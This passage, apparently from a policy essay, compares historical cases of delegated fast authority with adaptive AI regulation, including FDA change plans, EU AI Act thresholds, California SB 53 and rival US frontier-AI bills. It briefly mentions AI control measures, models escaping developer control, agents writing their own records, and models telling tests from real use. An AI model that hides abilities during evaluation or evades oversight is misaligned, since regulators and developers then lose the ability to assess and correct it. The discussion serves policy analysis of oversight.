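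Checking old accounts would have done little without a penalty. *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* (Santhi Hejeebu, 2005) explains how the Company used private trade to make dismissal costly. It paid its agents modest salaries but let them trade within Asia for themselves. Dismissed agents lost both sources of income, so dismissal was a serious threat even from 8,000 kilometres away.

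That threat weakened after 1757, when victory at the Battle of Plassey gave the Company's agents power over the government of Bengal. An agent who expected to earn £1,000 a year from private trade for ten years would lose at most £10,000, plus his salary, if he were dismissed. Robert Clive, who commanded at Plassey, received £234,000 from Bengal's new ruler. A parliamentary committee later traced more than £2 million in presents to the Company's servants and their allies over about nine years. People who could make a fortune that quickly had much less reason to worry about what the directors would think a year later.

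History Home's *The Regulating Act for India, 1773* records that by 1773 the East India Company could no longer meet its payments, which included £400,000 a year to the British government. Parliament lent it money and passed the Regulating Act, which created a governor-general and a council of four. The Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *India* describes them as nominated partly by the Company and partly by the government. Milestone Documents' *British Regulating Act* notes that they served for five years and that the directors could ask the king to remove them. The directors also had to pass news from India to ministers in London.

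The Act tried to give officials reasons to be honest. It banned senior officials from accepting presents or trading privately, and set up a court in Calcutta that was independent of the Company. The governor-general received £25,000 a year, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's Hydebooks site. Clive's gift was worth more than nine years of that salary.

One clause barred the Company's governments in Madras and Bombay from starting a war or making a treaty without Calcutta's consent, unless the danger was too urgent to wait for a reply. This left much to the local governments' judgement, as Bombay soon showed. In March 1775 it signed a treaty with one claimant to the leadership of the Maratha states and went to war on his behalf. Calcutta condemned the treaty and negotiated a different one in 1776. Then a letter arrived from London in which the directors approved the original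 treaty.

Warren Hastings, the governor-general, had only one of the council's five votes, and three members who had just arrived from Britain outvoted him on most major questions until one of them died in 1776. Dividing an emergency command had also caused trouble in Rome. In 217 BC, Roman voters gave a dictator's deputy power equal to the dictator's, and Devereaux describes how the dictator had to rescue the deputy's army. Parliament gave ministers closer control of the Company in 1784, and two years later it let the governor-general overrule the council.

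Punishment was slower still. Hastings left India in 1785. Parliament put him on trial in 1788 for his conduct there and acquitted him in 1795, when some of the events were more than twenty years old. Company records had preserved enough evidence for a trial, but nobody in Bengal could have relied on a trial held years later for protection.

### Forty-eight hours and sixty days

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in 1973, near the end of the Vietnam War. The law lets the president act first because a president can order an air strike in minutes, while Congress may take weeks to debate one. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into actual or imminent hostilities (Anderson, 2026, *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*). The president then has 60 days to stop using those forces unless Congress authorises their use,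 with up to 30 more days if the troops need them to withdraw safely.

The War Powers Resolution requires the fighting to stop if Congress does nothing. It also gave Congress a stronger power, to order a withdrawal by a simple majority in each house without the president's signature. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a similar power in an immigration case. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) explains that Congress now has to use a measure the president can veto, and that overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

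The reporting rule has worked better than the deadline. Presidents have sent Congress well over a hundred reports since 1973, but they usually avoid citing the clause that starts the sixty-day deadline. For decades the only report that cited it was about the 1975 rescue of the crew of the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship, and the operation was over before Congress received the report.

The dispute over Libya in 2011 was about the meaning of "hostilities", which the law never defines. American aircraft had joined a NATO campaign to protect civilians, and the campaign continued past 20 May, the sixtieth day after President Obama's report. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, argued in *Libya and War Powers* (2011) that the campaign did not amount to hostilities. He relied on four facts together: the mission was limited, American forces were in little danger, the fighting was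 unlikely to escalate, and the United States was using limited military means. He warned that reading the law mechanically could force a withdrawal when a situation called for more flexibility.

Government lawyers were divided. JURIST's *US Involvement and the War Powers Resolution* recounts that the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told Obama that the campaign did amount to hostilities, while the White House counsel sided with Koh. The House of Representatives then refused either to approve the operation or to cut off its funding.

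Koh's reading is hard to reconcile with the law's history. The House committee that worked on the law in 1973 wrote that it had chosen "hostilities" over "armed conflict" because the word was somewhat broader. In *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh* (2011), Koh accepted that American forces in Libya were in an armed conflict under international law. If the committee's account is right, a campaign that was an armed conflict would almost certainly also count as hostilities.

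New weapons made the argument easier to make. The safer American forces are, the less their operations look like hostilities under Koh's test, even if they kill just as many people. Koh acknowledged that drones and other remote weapons might be a reason to rewrite the law, according to Government Executive's *Senators, administration clash over Libya operations* (2011), but nobody rewrote it. In November 2025, the Trump administration used a similar argument for its strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs, according to Just Security. Drones carried out most of the strikes, and the boats' crews were too far away to endanger Americans.

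The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 was a much larger test. On 1 May, the day of the sixty-day deadline, President Trump told Congress that hostilities had "terminated" with a ceasefire on 7 April, although the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports and had fired on an Iranian ship since the ceasefire. Earlier presidents had also claimed that a pause stopped the sixty-day count and that renewed fighting started a new one. Brian Finucane, who co-wrote the Just Security article, calls this "salami-slicing". In July, Trump notified Congress that military action had resumed (CBS News, *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers*, 2026). On the salami-slicing theory, that gave him another sixty days.

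Congress objected repeatedly to the Iran war but could not stop it. In June, the Senate passed a resolution telling the president to end the war or seek approval, but the resolution had no legal force (Outside the Beltway, *Congress Invokes War Powers Resolution on Iran War*, 2026). In July, the House voted 214 to 208 to halt military action, its second such vote (Jalonick, *House again passes resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran*, 2026). An advocacy group sued in September after another attempt failed (Hurowitz, *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War*, 2026). The war was still going on in late November. Democrats had just won both houses, but Anderson expected them to fall well short of the votes to override a veto (*Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, 2026).

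Anderson thinks the law still has some effect. Presidents adjust the pace and scope of operations so that they can claim to comply, and a long war makes them depend more on Congress, which controls the money. Courts have usually declined to intervene, but most have avoided ruling it out for good. Both pressures take months or years to have an effect, but the law was supposed to settle the matter in sixty days.

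### Quick decisions under a slow mandate

When a legislature makes its central bank independent, unelected officials can set interest rates without asking permission each time, so they can respond to a financial crisis overnight. But economists' main argument for independence is that it makes policy more patient, because elected governments have a reason to break their promises to keep inflation low.

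Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), and Robert Barro and David Gordon later gave it a simple mathematical form. Let π be inflation, e the inflation that people expected when they agreed wages, and b the value of the extra employment from each point of surprise inflation. The government wants to minimise

π²/2 − b(π − e)

The first term is the harm from inflation, and the second is the benefit of a surprise. Whatever people expect, the government does best by choosing π = b. If b is 4, it chooses 4% inflation. Workers and firms know this and expect 4%, so there is no surprise, employment does not rise, and the country suffers a loss of 8. A promise of zero inflation would avoid the loss, but once people believed it, the government would gain by breaking it.

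Kenneth Rogoff suggested in 1985 that governments should appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than they do. If the banker's b is 1 instead of 4, inflation is 1% and the loss to the country is 0.5. But such a banker may do too little about unemployment when the economy suffers a shock.

In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared sixteen rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and 7.6% in New Zealand and 8.5% in Spain, which had the least independent ones. Countries with more independent central banks did not grow more slowly.

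A comparison of sixteen countries can't show that central bank independence caused lower inflation. The economist Adam Posen argued that countries with a strong financial industry opposed to inflation tend to get both independent central banks and low inflation. In 1992, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that legal independence was unrelated to inflation in developing countries, but that inflation was higher where governors changed more often. More recently, President Erdoğan removed three governors of Turkey's central bank between July 2019 and March 2021, although the bank had been legally independent since 2001. The bank then cut interest rates while prices were rising fast, and inflation reached 85% in October 2022.

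In Britain, the legislature keeps some control over how interest rates are set. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the government sets the inflation target, and a committee at the Bank chooses the interest rate. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in a public letter. The government can take back control of interest rates in an extreme emergency, but its power is limited too. Its order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case.

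Interest rate changes take up to about two years to have their full effect on prices, so the Bank acts on a forecast, which gives it what Deutsch called lead. Forecasts can be badly wrong. In October 2022, British inflation reached 11.1% against a target of 2%, and the governor was writing letters of explanation every few months. The letters had no further consequence for the people who wrote them, and inflation was back at 2% in May 2024.

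Critics of this weak accountability also object that the Bank's work has outgrown its mandate. It bought £895 billion of bonds after 2009, which raised the prices of shares and houses and so helped people who already owned them. Parliament had given the Bank an inflation target without deciding who should bear such side effects. A House of Lords committee proposed in 2023 that Parliament review the Bank's remit and performance every five years. Until such a review takes place, the Bank can pursue its legal goal in ways that few legislators had in mind when they set it.

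### Thirty-six seconds over Lake Constance

Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart by giving instructions minutes in advance. In case a controller makes a mistake, large airliners also carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will be closest. At cruising height, TCAS warns the pilots about 48 seconds before that point and, at about 35 seconds, tells them to climb or descend. The two aircraft's computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

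On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested. Technicians had switched off part of the radar system, including its visual collision warning, and the main telephone lines were down. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't reach Zurich by phone.

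The Zurich controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew were already descending, and the controller repeated his instruction, so they continued down. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

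The two crews died because they followed reasonable instructions from different sources. Either source would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. One plane would have climbed as the other descended if both had obeyed TCAS, and if both had ignored it, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed about 1,100 feet below.

Germany's accident investigators reported in 2004 that international regulations on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Tupolev's own manual put the controller's instructions first. A similar conflict had already occurred in January 2001, when a Japan Airlines crew followed a controller instead of TCAS and narrowly missed another of the airline's aircraft. About a hundred people were hurt in the violent manoeuvre. Japan asked the International Civil Aviation Organization to clarify the rules, but the organization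 had not done so by the time of the Überlingen accident. The Japanese investigators published their final report eleven days after that accident.

Since November 2003, international rules have clearly required pilots to follow the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) even when a controller has told them to do something else. Once pilots report that they are following it, the controller must not try to change their flight path until they report that the conflict is over. The controller then takes charge again. Warnings about hitting the ground or losing lift still take priority over TCAS, which detects only other aircraft.

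The rule makes sense because, in the last half-minute, current information and coordination between aircraft matter more than a wider view. The controller can see many aircraft and plan several minutes ahead, but needs several seconds to give an instruction and hear it repeated. TCAS tracks only a small part of the traffic, but its information is about a second old. It can also coordinate with the other aircraft, which a controller who doesn't know what TCAS has advised can't do.

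### Who decides when the power starts and stops?

All five arrangements grant authority in advance, so the quick party doesn't have to ask before acting. They differ in who decides whether the conditions for using that authority are met. TCAS compares a calculated time with a fixed limit. Britain's statistics office measures inflation, so the Bank can't hide a missed target by redefining inflation. By contrast, Bombay's council judged for itself whether a war was too urgent to discuss, and the president's lawyers interpret the word "hostilities".

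The same difference would arise if a bank let an AI agent freeze customers' accounts. A rule that allowed a freeze when fraud was "imminent" would let the agent decide what that meant, while a rule based on the number of payments to new recipients in an hour would give it less discretion. The second rule would miss some frauds, much as an inflation target misses the effect of bond purchases on house prices, so the bank would still need someone to look for what it missed.

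Expiry dates also worked best where the quick party lost something it needed when time ran out. A Roman dictator who overstayed would have faced officials who had never left their posts and citizen soldiers who expected to go home. After the sixtieth day of a war, American troops still have their orders, fuel and ammunition, and somebody has to make the president withdraw them. An AI agent whose passwords stop working on Friday is in the dictator's position. An agent whose owner has merely promised to switch it off on Friday is closer to the president's. (Sunset clauses in technology law depend on the same default.)

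Expiry can also do harm. A war may need to continue on the sixty-first day, and an AI system that runs a hospital's drug orders shouldn't stop in the middle of a night shift. Congress allowed thirty extra days for troops to withdraw safely. When the licence for a system that people depend on expires, they would need a similar period and staff who could take over the work.

Dividing authority according to the time available is useful when waiting would be disastrous. Trading halts instead stop the fast programs, because a market, unlike an aircraft in flight, can pause for five minutes. An AI agent that sends marketing emails can safely stop and wait for a person, while one that balances an electricity grid may need authority to act first. The Überlingen collision also showed that everyone involved has to know exactly when authority changes hands and when it returns.

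### What later review can do

Reviewing decisions afterwards can deter a quick actor who will still be around to face the consequences of a bad one, and it can improve the rules for later decisions. The East India Company used review mainly as a deterrent, which failed once agents could get rich before the review reached them. Aviation investigators use it mainly to learn. Their work after the Überlingen collision helped change what pilots everywhere do, but the collision killed 71 people, and a faster response to the earlier near miss in Japan might have saved them.

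Reviewing officials' decisions through written records takes many readers. The East India Company received about 9,000 large volumes of records from India between 1793 and 1813, and more than 12,000 in the following sixteen years. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, who worked at its London office for 35 years, told a parliamentary committee in 1852 that having to write down every decision for somebody else to read was a strong protection against bad government. He was probably right, but the Company needed a large staff of clerks to read the reports of a few thousand officials. A company running a million AI agents couldn't hire enough people to review their decisions this way.

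The directors also got almost all their information from the people they were checking. An AI agent's owner may be in the same position if the agent writes its own record of what it did. A flight recorder is a better model because it stores instrument readings automatically and the crew can't alter them afterwards.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Four of the five quick actors were people, with careers and reputations to protect. Cincinnatus expected to live among other Romans after giving up command. Company agents wanted to retire with their fortunes to England, where Parliament could put them on trial. An AI agent faces nothing similar when its task ends, and deleting it may not deter the next one. Governments can still fine the company that runs it and prosecute its managers. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic company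 over how it had staffed and run the control centre that night.

TCAS is the only machine among the quick actors, and its powers are very limited. It can advise pilots to climb or descend, but it can't reroute the aircraft. It also changes slowly. Engineers completed a standard for an improved version in 2008, partly because of Überlingen, and European regulators gave airlines until December 2015 to fit it to existing aircraft. Pilots could therefore learn what to expect from TCAS and train for it. The strict rule that pilots follow its advice would be much harder to defend if its maker replaced it every four months with a version that behaved differently.

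The quick actors' abilities usually changed slowly too. A dictator in 210 BC had much the same powers as one a century earlier. The East India Company is the exception, which makes it the closest of the five cases to AI. The historian Gerald Bryant estimates that its army grew from about 3,000 regular soldiers in 1749 to 67,000 in 1778, doubling roughly every six and a half years. The controls that had suited a trading company stopped working within a decade of the Battle of Plassey in 1757, but Parliament didn't pass the Regulating Act until 1773. By then the Company's agents had conquered a country that the directors had never planned to govern. The time horizons of leading AI models have been doubling about twenty times as fast as the Company's army did.

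## Can rules be written to change as fast as what they govern?

Parliament took sixteen years after the Battle of Plassey to rewrite the East India Company's rules. A legislature can shorten such delays by writing a way to change the rules into the original law, for example by letting an agency adjust a number or approve certain changes in advance. Lawyers call such rules adaptive. Several now apply to AI or to machines that use it, and officials have used some far more than others.

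### Approving a change before anyone makes it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software that reads scans, before companies can sell them. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a company ordinarily must make a new submission each time it wants to change a device significantly. This rule suits a hip implant better than software that its maker could retrain every month.

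In December 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024), the FDA authorises the plan as part of the original application, and the company can then make the listed changes without applying again. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks for a description of each change, a protocol for making and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks.

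Suppose a company sells software that detects bleeding in brain scans and plans to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner. Its protocol might require each new version to find at least 95% of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. If a version finds 94%, the company can't release it under the plan. If the company wants the software to detect tumours as well, it has to apply again, because the plan doesn't cover that.

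The FDA deliberates before the change, so the update itself involves almost no feedback delay. But this works only for changes a company can foresee and test. The maker of a general-purpose model often can't list what its next model will be able to do, and a plan that allowed "better reasoning" would allow almost anything. A hospital could still use the method for one narrow job it gives a general-purpose model.

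The FDA took more than five and a half years to produce its guidance for quick updates. It proposed the idea in a discussion paper in April 2019 and published the final guidance in December 2024. It revised the guidance much faster, issuing the current version on 18 August 2025, according to Yoo (2025).

### A number that an agency may change

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses this risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. The company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The company can argue that its model doesn't belong in this group, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold.

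Legislators expected the number to become outdated, so Article 51 requires the Commission to update it when necessary through a delegated act, which changes a limited part of a law without new legislation. The European Parliament and the national governments have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months. At that rate, a company in August 2026 could match a model that was just above the threshold in August 2024 with an eighth of the computing power, about 1.25 × 10^24 operations, and the presumption would not apply. As companies spend more on training, more models also cross the threshold, including some that are no longer near the frontier. Epoch AI had counted more than thirty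 above it by June 2025. The Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI, warns that a threshold can miss models it should cover and, at the same time, cover models it shouldn't.

In the Act's first two years, the Commission did not use its power to change the threshold. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, as the first formal amendments to the Act since its adoption in June 2024. These amendments came through ordinary legislation, and their most important effect was to move deadlines.

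| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

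Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the date for labels. The amendments also added bans, including one on apps that make fake nude images, and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

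The delay came from another slow institution, the standards bodies, which hadn't finished the detailed technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025 (Euronews, 2025), and it took effect six days before the main deadline. Eight months is quick for EU legislation, but a company that had spent a year preparing for August 2026 gained little over one that had counted on a delay, and both will remember that as December 2027 approaches. People can't plan around a law that may change, which is the usual objection to adaptive rules.

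The Commission originally wanted the high-risk duties to begin once it confirmed that the standards were ready, or on the new dates at the latest. Parliament and the governments preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan around. But if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice.

### Reviews and expiry dates

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

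SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year, including the computing threshold, and recommend changes to the legislature. The first review is due by 1 January 2027. LawAI had warned in 2025 that the state's AI laws would probably lack any updating mechanism unless somebody championed one, and noted that SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, largely lacked one. SB 53 does better, but the department cannot make the changes itself. If it proposed a new threshold in January 2027 and legislators passed it that year, the change would normally take effect on 1 January 2028.

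Under SB 53, a developer may revise its own safety framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The detailed rules can therefore change fast enough to keep up with the technology, but the company that has to obey them also writes them.

SB 53 has no general expiry date. A sunset clause, under which a rule expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it, would force legislators to decide whether to keep the law, which a review would not require them to do. Whether a rule is renewed depends on who wants to keep it. Congress set its 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons to expire after ten years, and in 2004 opponents only had to wait for it to lapse. Congress also set an expiry date for Section 702, which lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants. The agencies wanted to keep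 that power, and Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

A sunset clause on a safety rule would tend to help AI companies, which could stall until the rule expired, but a sunset clause on something the companies want would give them a reason to return to Congress and bargain. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a clause of the second kind, in a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The bill that the same two representatives introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would override a narrower set of state rules, but with no expiry date. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53 among the bill's targets, so the state's annual review could end up recommending changes to rules that California could no longer enforce.

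### A permit that a regulator can narrow in days

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". That week, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), three of the cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get around police who were slowing traffic.

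The California DMV could act quickly because Waymo needs the state's permission to operate. It added a freeway restriction to Waymo's existing deployment permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*) and to its testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). This required no new law, and Waymo could still drive on city streets.

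Gaining permission takes much longer. Under rules that the DMV approved in April 2026, a company has to test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, then submit a structured case that the cars are safe (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). The California Public Utilities Commission, which separately regulates paid rides, took 198 days to approve a request that Waymo filed in January (based on dates in CPUC, 2026). California thus changes its terms for driverless cars slowly but can withdraw permission quickly, much like the hosts that kept their microbes cooperating in Frean and Abraham's model.

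The order came quickly, but the problem was not new. Waymo cars had driven into construction zones on 18 May, after which the DMV imposed restrictions and the company made corrections. Six months later its cars did it again. This time the restriction stays until Waymo shows that its corrections work, which gives the company a strong reason to hurry. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the Burlingame incident caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV therefore acted before anyone was hurt there, though passengers who switch to human drivers face risks too.

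Regulators would find this harder to do with AI models. No American developer needs a permit to release one, so an agency would have no permit to restrict. A company that lets people download a model also can't recall it, whereas Waymo keeps control of its cars on the road.

### Private regulators with public licences

An agency that can act in days still needs to know what to look for, and AI companies can pay experts far more than governments do. To address this, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that a government set the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, and they would compete to find better methods. The government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

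No country regulates AI this way yet. The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would come close for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which would report on the developer's safety practices at least every six months. Applicants for a licence would have to explain how they would keep their methods up to date, and the government would have to revoke the licence if technology made those methods obsolete. Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model, praises the bill for not fixing one testing method in law. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a similar case.

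The threat of losing a licence is the bill's best feature for keeping pace with AI. A verifier with outdated tests could lose its business, whereas nobody at the European Commission loses a job if the 10^25 threshold becomes outdated. Six months between reports is still a long gap, since a time horizon that doubled every four months would grow 2.8-fold in that time. The bill partly deals with this by giving verifiers seven days to report if they conclude that an earlier finding no longer holds.

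The main danger is that verifiers will compete to be lenient. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less.

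Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would hire its own verifier, as the Gujarat factories did. The government could order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings, similar to the rechecking in Gujarat. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so a careless verifier would face almost no penalty beyond losing its licence.

Anthropic has circulated a rival bill in Congress that drops the licence. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves under the bill. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price, which Hadfield and Clark's proposal relied on the licence to prevent.

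### Who waits while the slow party decides?

A rule's default is what happens until somebody makes a decision. A new medical device stays off the market until the FDA approves it, and a driverless taxi stays off California's roads until the company has its permit. In both cases a fast-moving company has to wait for a slower regulator. The competing AI bills would instead both let a company release a model without approval, but they differ in what the government would have to do to stop it.

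| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The Commerce Secretary |
| When the developer has to stop | After the court orders it | On receiving the Secretary's order |
| How a court treats the government's view | Decides every question afresh | Upholds a final order unless it is arbitrary or unlawful |
| Evaluators | Register with the government | Need a licence |
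| Government's power to set standards for evaluators | None | Yes |

Both bills cover similar disasters, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic's draft also requires the risk to be imminent and to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend the model. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

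If the Commerce Secretary issued a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act on 1 March to take a model out of use, the developer would have to comply immediately and would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to rule, and the order would lapse by 15 April. To keep the model out of use, the Secretary would need to issue a final order before then, with written findings. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on fresh findings. The developer couldn't go to court until the final order, except on constitutional grounds. The orders would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer usually couldn't get around them by releasing one of those instead.

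A little arithmetic shows what the default is worth. Let p be the chance that a model is too dangerous to use, H the harm it does each day if it is, and B the daily benefit if it isn't. If the decision takes D days, keeping the model in use costs pHD on average, while suspending it costs (1 − p)BD. Suspension is better when

pH > (1 − p)B

If p is 1% and B is $10 million, H has to exceed $990 million a day. The time a court takes to decide cancels out of the comparison, so it doesn't affect which default is better. But the cost of the wrong default grows in proportion to that time, so a decision that takes 200 days instead of two makes the cost a hundred times as large.

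This assumes that harm and benefit accumulate evenly. If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon in its first week, a court ruling in the second would come too late, so the case for stopping first is stronger than the formula suggests. United Nations University's *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves* goes further than either bill, at least for automated markets in Africa. It recommends that no such market operate on a large scale until it has been stress-tested and a named regulator can withdraw it.

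However, approval before release is reliable only if the tests behind it are. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Some critics quoted in Zvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* also object that prior approval would slow useful products and concentrate power in regulators.

The best argument for Anthropic's draft is that a Commerce Secretary who could stop any model with a letter might use the threat against a company that had annoyed the president. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" has already targeted. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection, because its orders expire and the Secretary has to justify them in writing. But 45 days without a model could ruin a smaller developer, even if the Secretary turned out to be wrong. A court could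 hear an emergency request within a day or two, which would remove much of the difference between the bills if judges were willing to act on incomplete evidence. Anthropic's draft makes that unlikely, because it requires a detailed case from the government and gives the government's judgement no special weight.

Neither bill is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee in September. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act was still awaiting action in October and will die if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Anthropic's text was a discussion draft when Politico published it on 16 October, and Anthropic has since promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

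### Do officials use the power to update?

Computing thresholds predate AI law. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of powerful computers to countries such as China, India and Russia. In 1996 civilian buyers there could import machines of up to 7,000 million operations a second without an individual licence. By early 2002 the government had raised the limit several times, to 190,000 million, a 27-fold increase in six years. Congress slowed these increases from late 1997 by requiring six months' notice of each one, and later cut the notice period to 60 days. Government auditors complained in 2002 that officials hadn't properly justified the latest change.

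Other thresholds have hardly moved. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s. The Treasury set that figure by regulation and could have raised it, but it was still $10,000 in 2024, when the original amount would have been worth more than $70,000. Inflation had made the rule much stricter without anyone deciding to tighten it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set an interim reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and required the Commerce Department to replace it with one that it would update regularly. President Trump revoked the order fifteen months later, before the department had finalised a replacement.

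These cases are too few to prove a general rule, but they suggest that a power to update is most useful when someone influential presses officials to use it. Computer makers lost sales whenever the export limit fell behind advances in computing. Banks also wanted a higher cash-reporting threshold, but police found the reports useful. An AI threshold that had become too lax would save developers money, so they would have little reason to complain, and they would know more than the regulator about what smaller models could do. This would make it easier for developers to capture the process, even without bribery or threats.

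The FRONTIER Act would make this worse because officials could raise its 10^26 threshold but never lower it. They would have to review the threshold at least every two years, and any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after they published it. If training a model with dangerous abilities came to require less computation than the threshold, only Congress could extend the law to such models. Anthropic's draft is even more rigid because it would bar the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

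Rules need some rigidity to keep democratic consent. Voters can remove a legislator who sets a bad threshold, but few will see an agency's technical notice. Since 2024, American courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so an agency that stretches an old statute to cover a new kind of AI is more likely to lose in court. Congress can still explicitly give an agency the power to change a threshold. In the EU, elected politicians can veto changes made through delegated acts, although a busy parliament can consent by doing nothing.

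A legislature could instead make the number change automatically, as American income tax brackets have risen with inflation since 1985. A threshold of 10^25 operations that halved every eight months would match Epoch AI's estimate of how fast training becomes more efficient, and officials would have to act only if that estimate proved wrong. After four years the threshold would be about 1.6 × 10^23. It would still cover models about as capable as those that worried legislators at the start, but far more developers could afford to train one, so the regulator would have many more developers to supervise.

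## Should institutions be sped up or AI slowed down?

A government whose regulator has more and more developers to supervise can speed up its institutions, slow AI down, or do some of both. In the tracking model from control theory, the shortfall is g/(g + k), where g is the growth rate of the need for testing and k is the regulator's correction rate. The two remedies are interchangeable in this model because the shortfall depends only on the ratio of g to k, so halving g has the same effect as doubling k.

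| Time the regulator takes to close half a gap | Need doubles every 4 months | Need doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 75% | 50% |
| 4 months | 50% | 25% |

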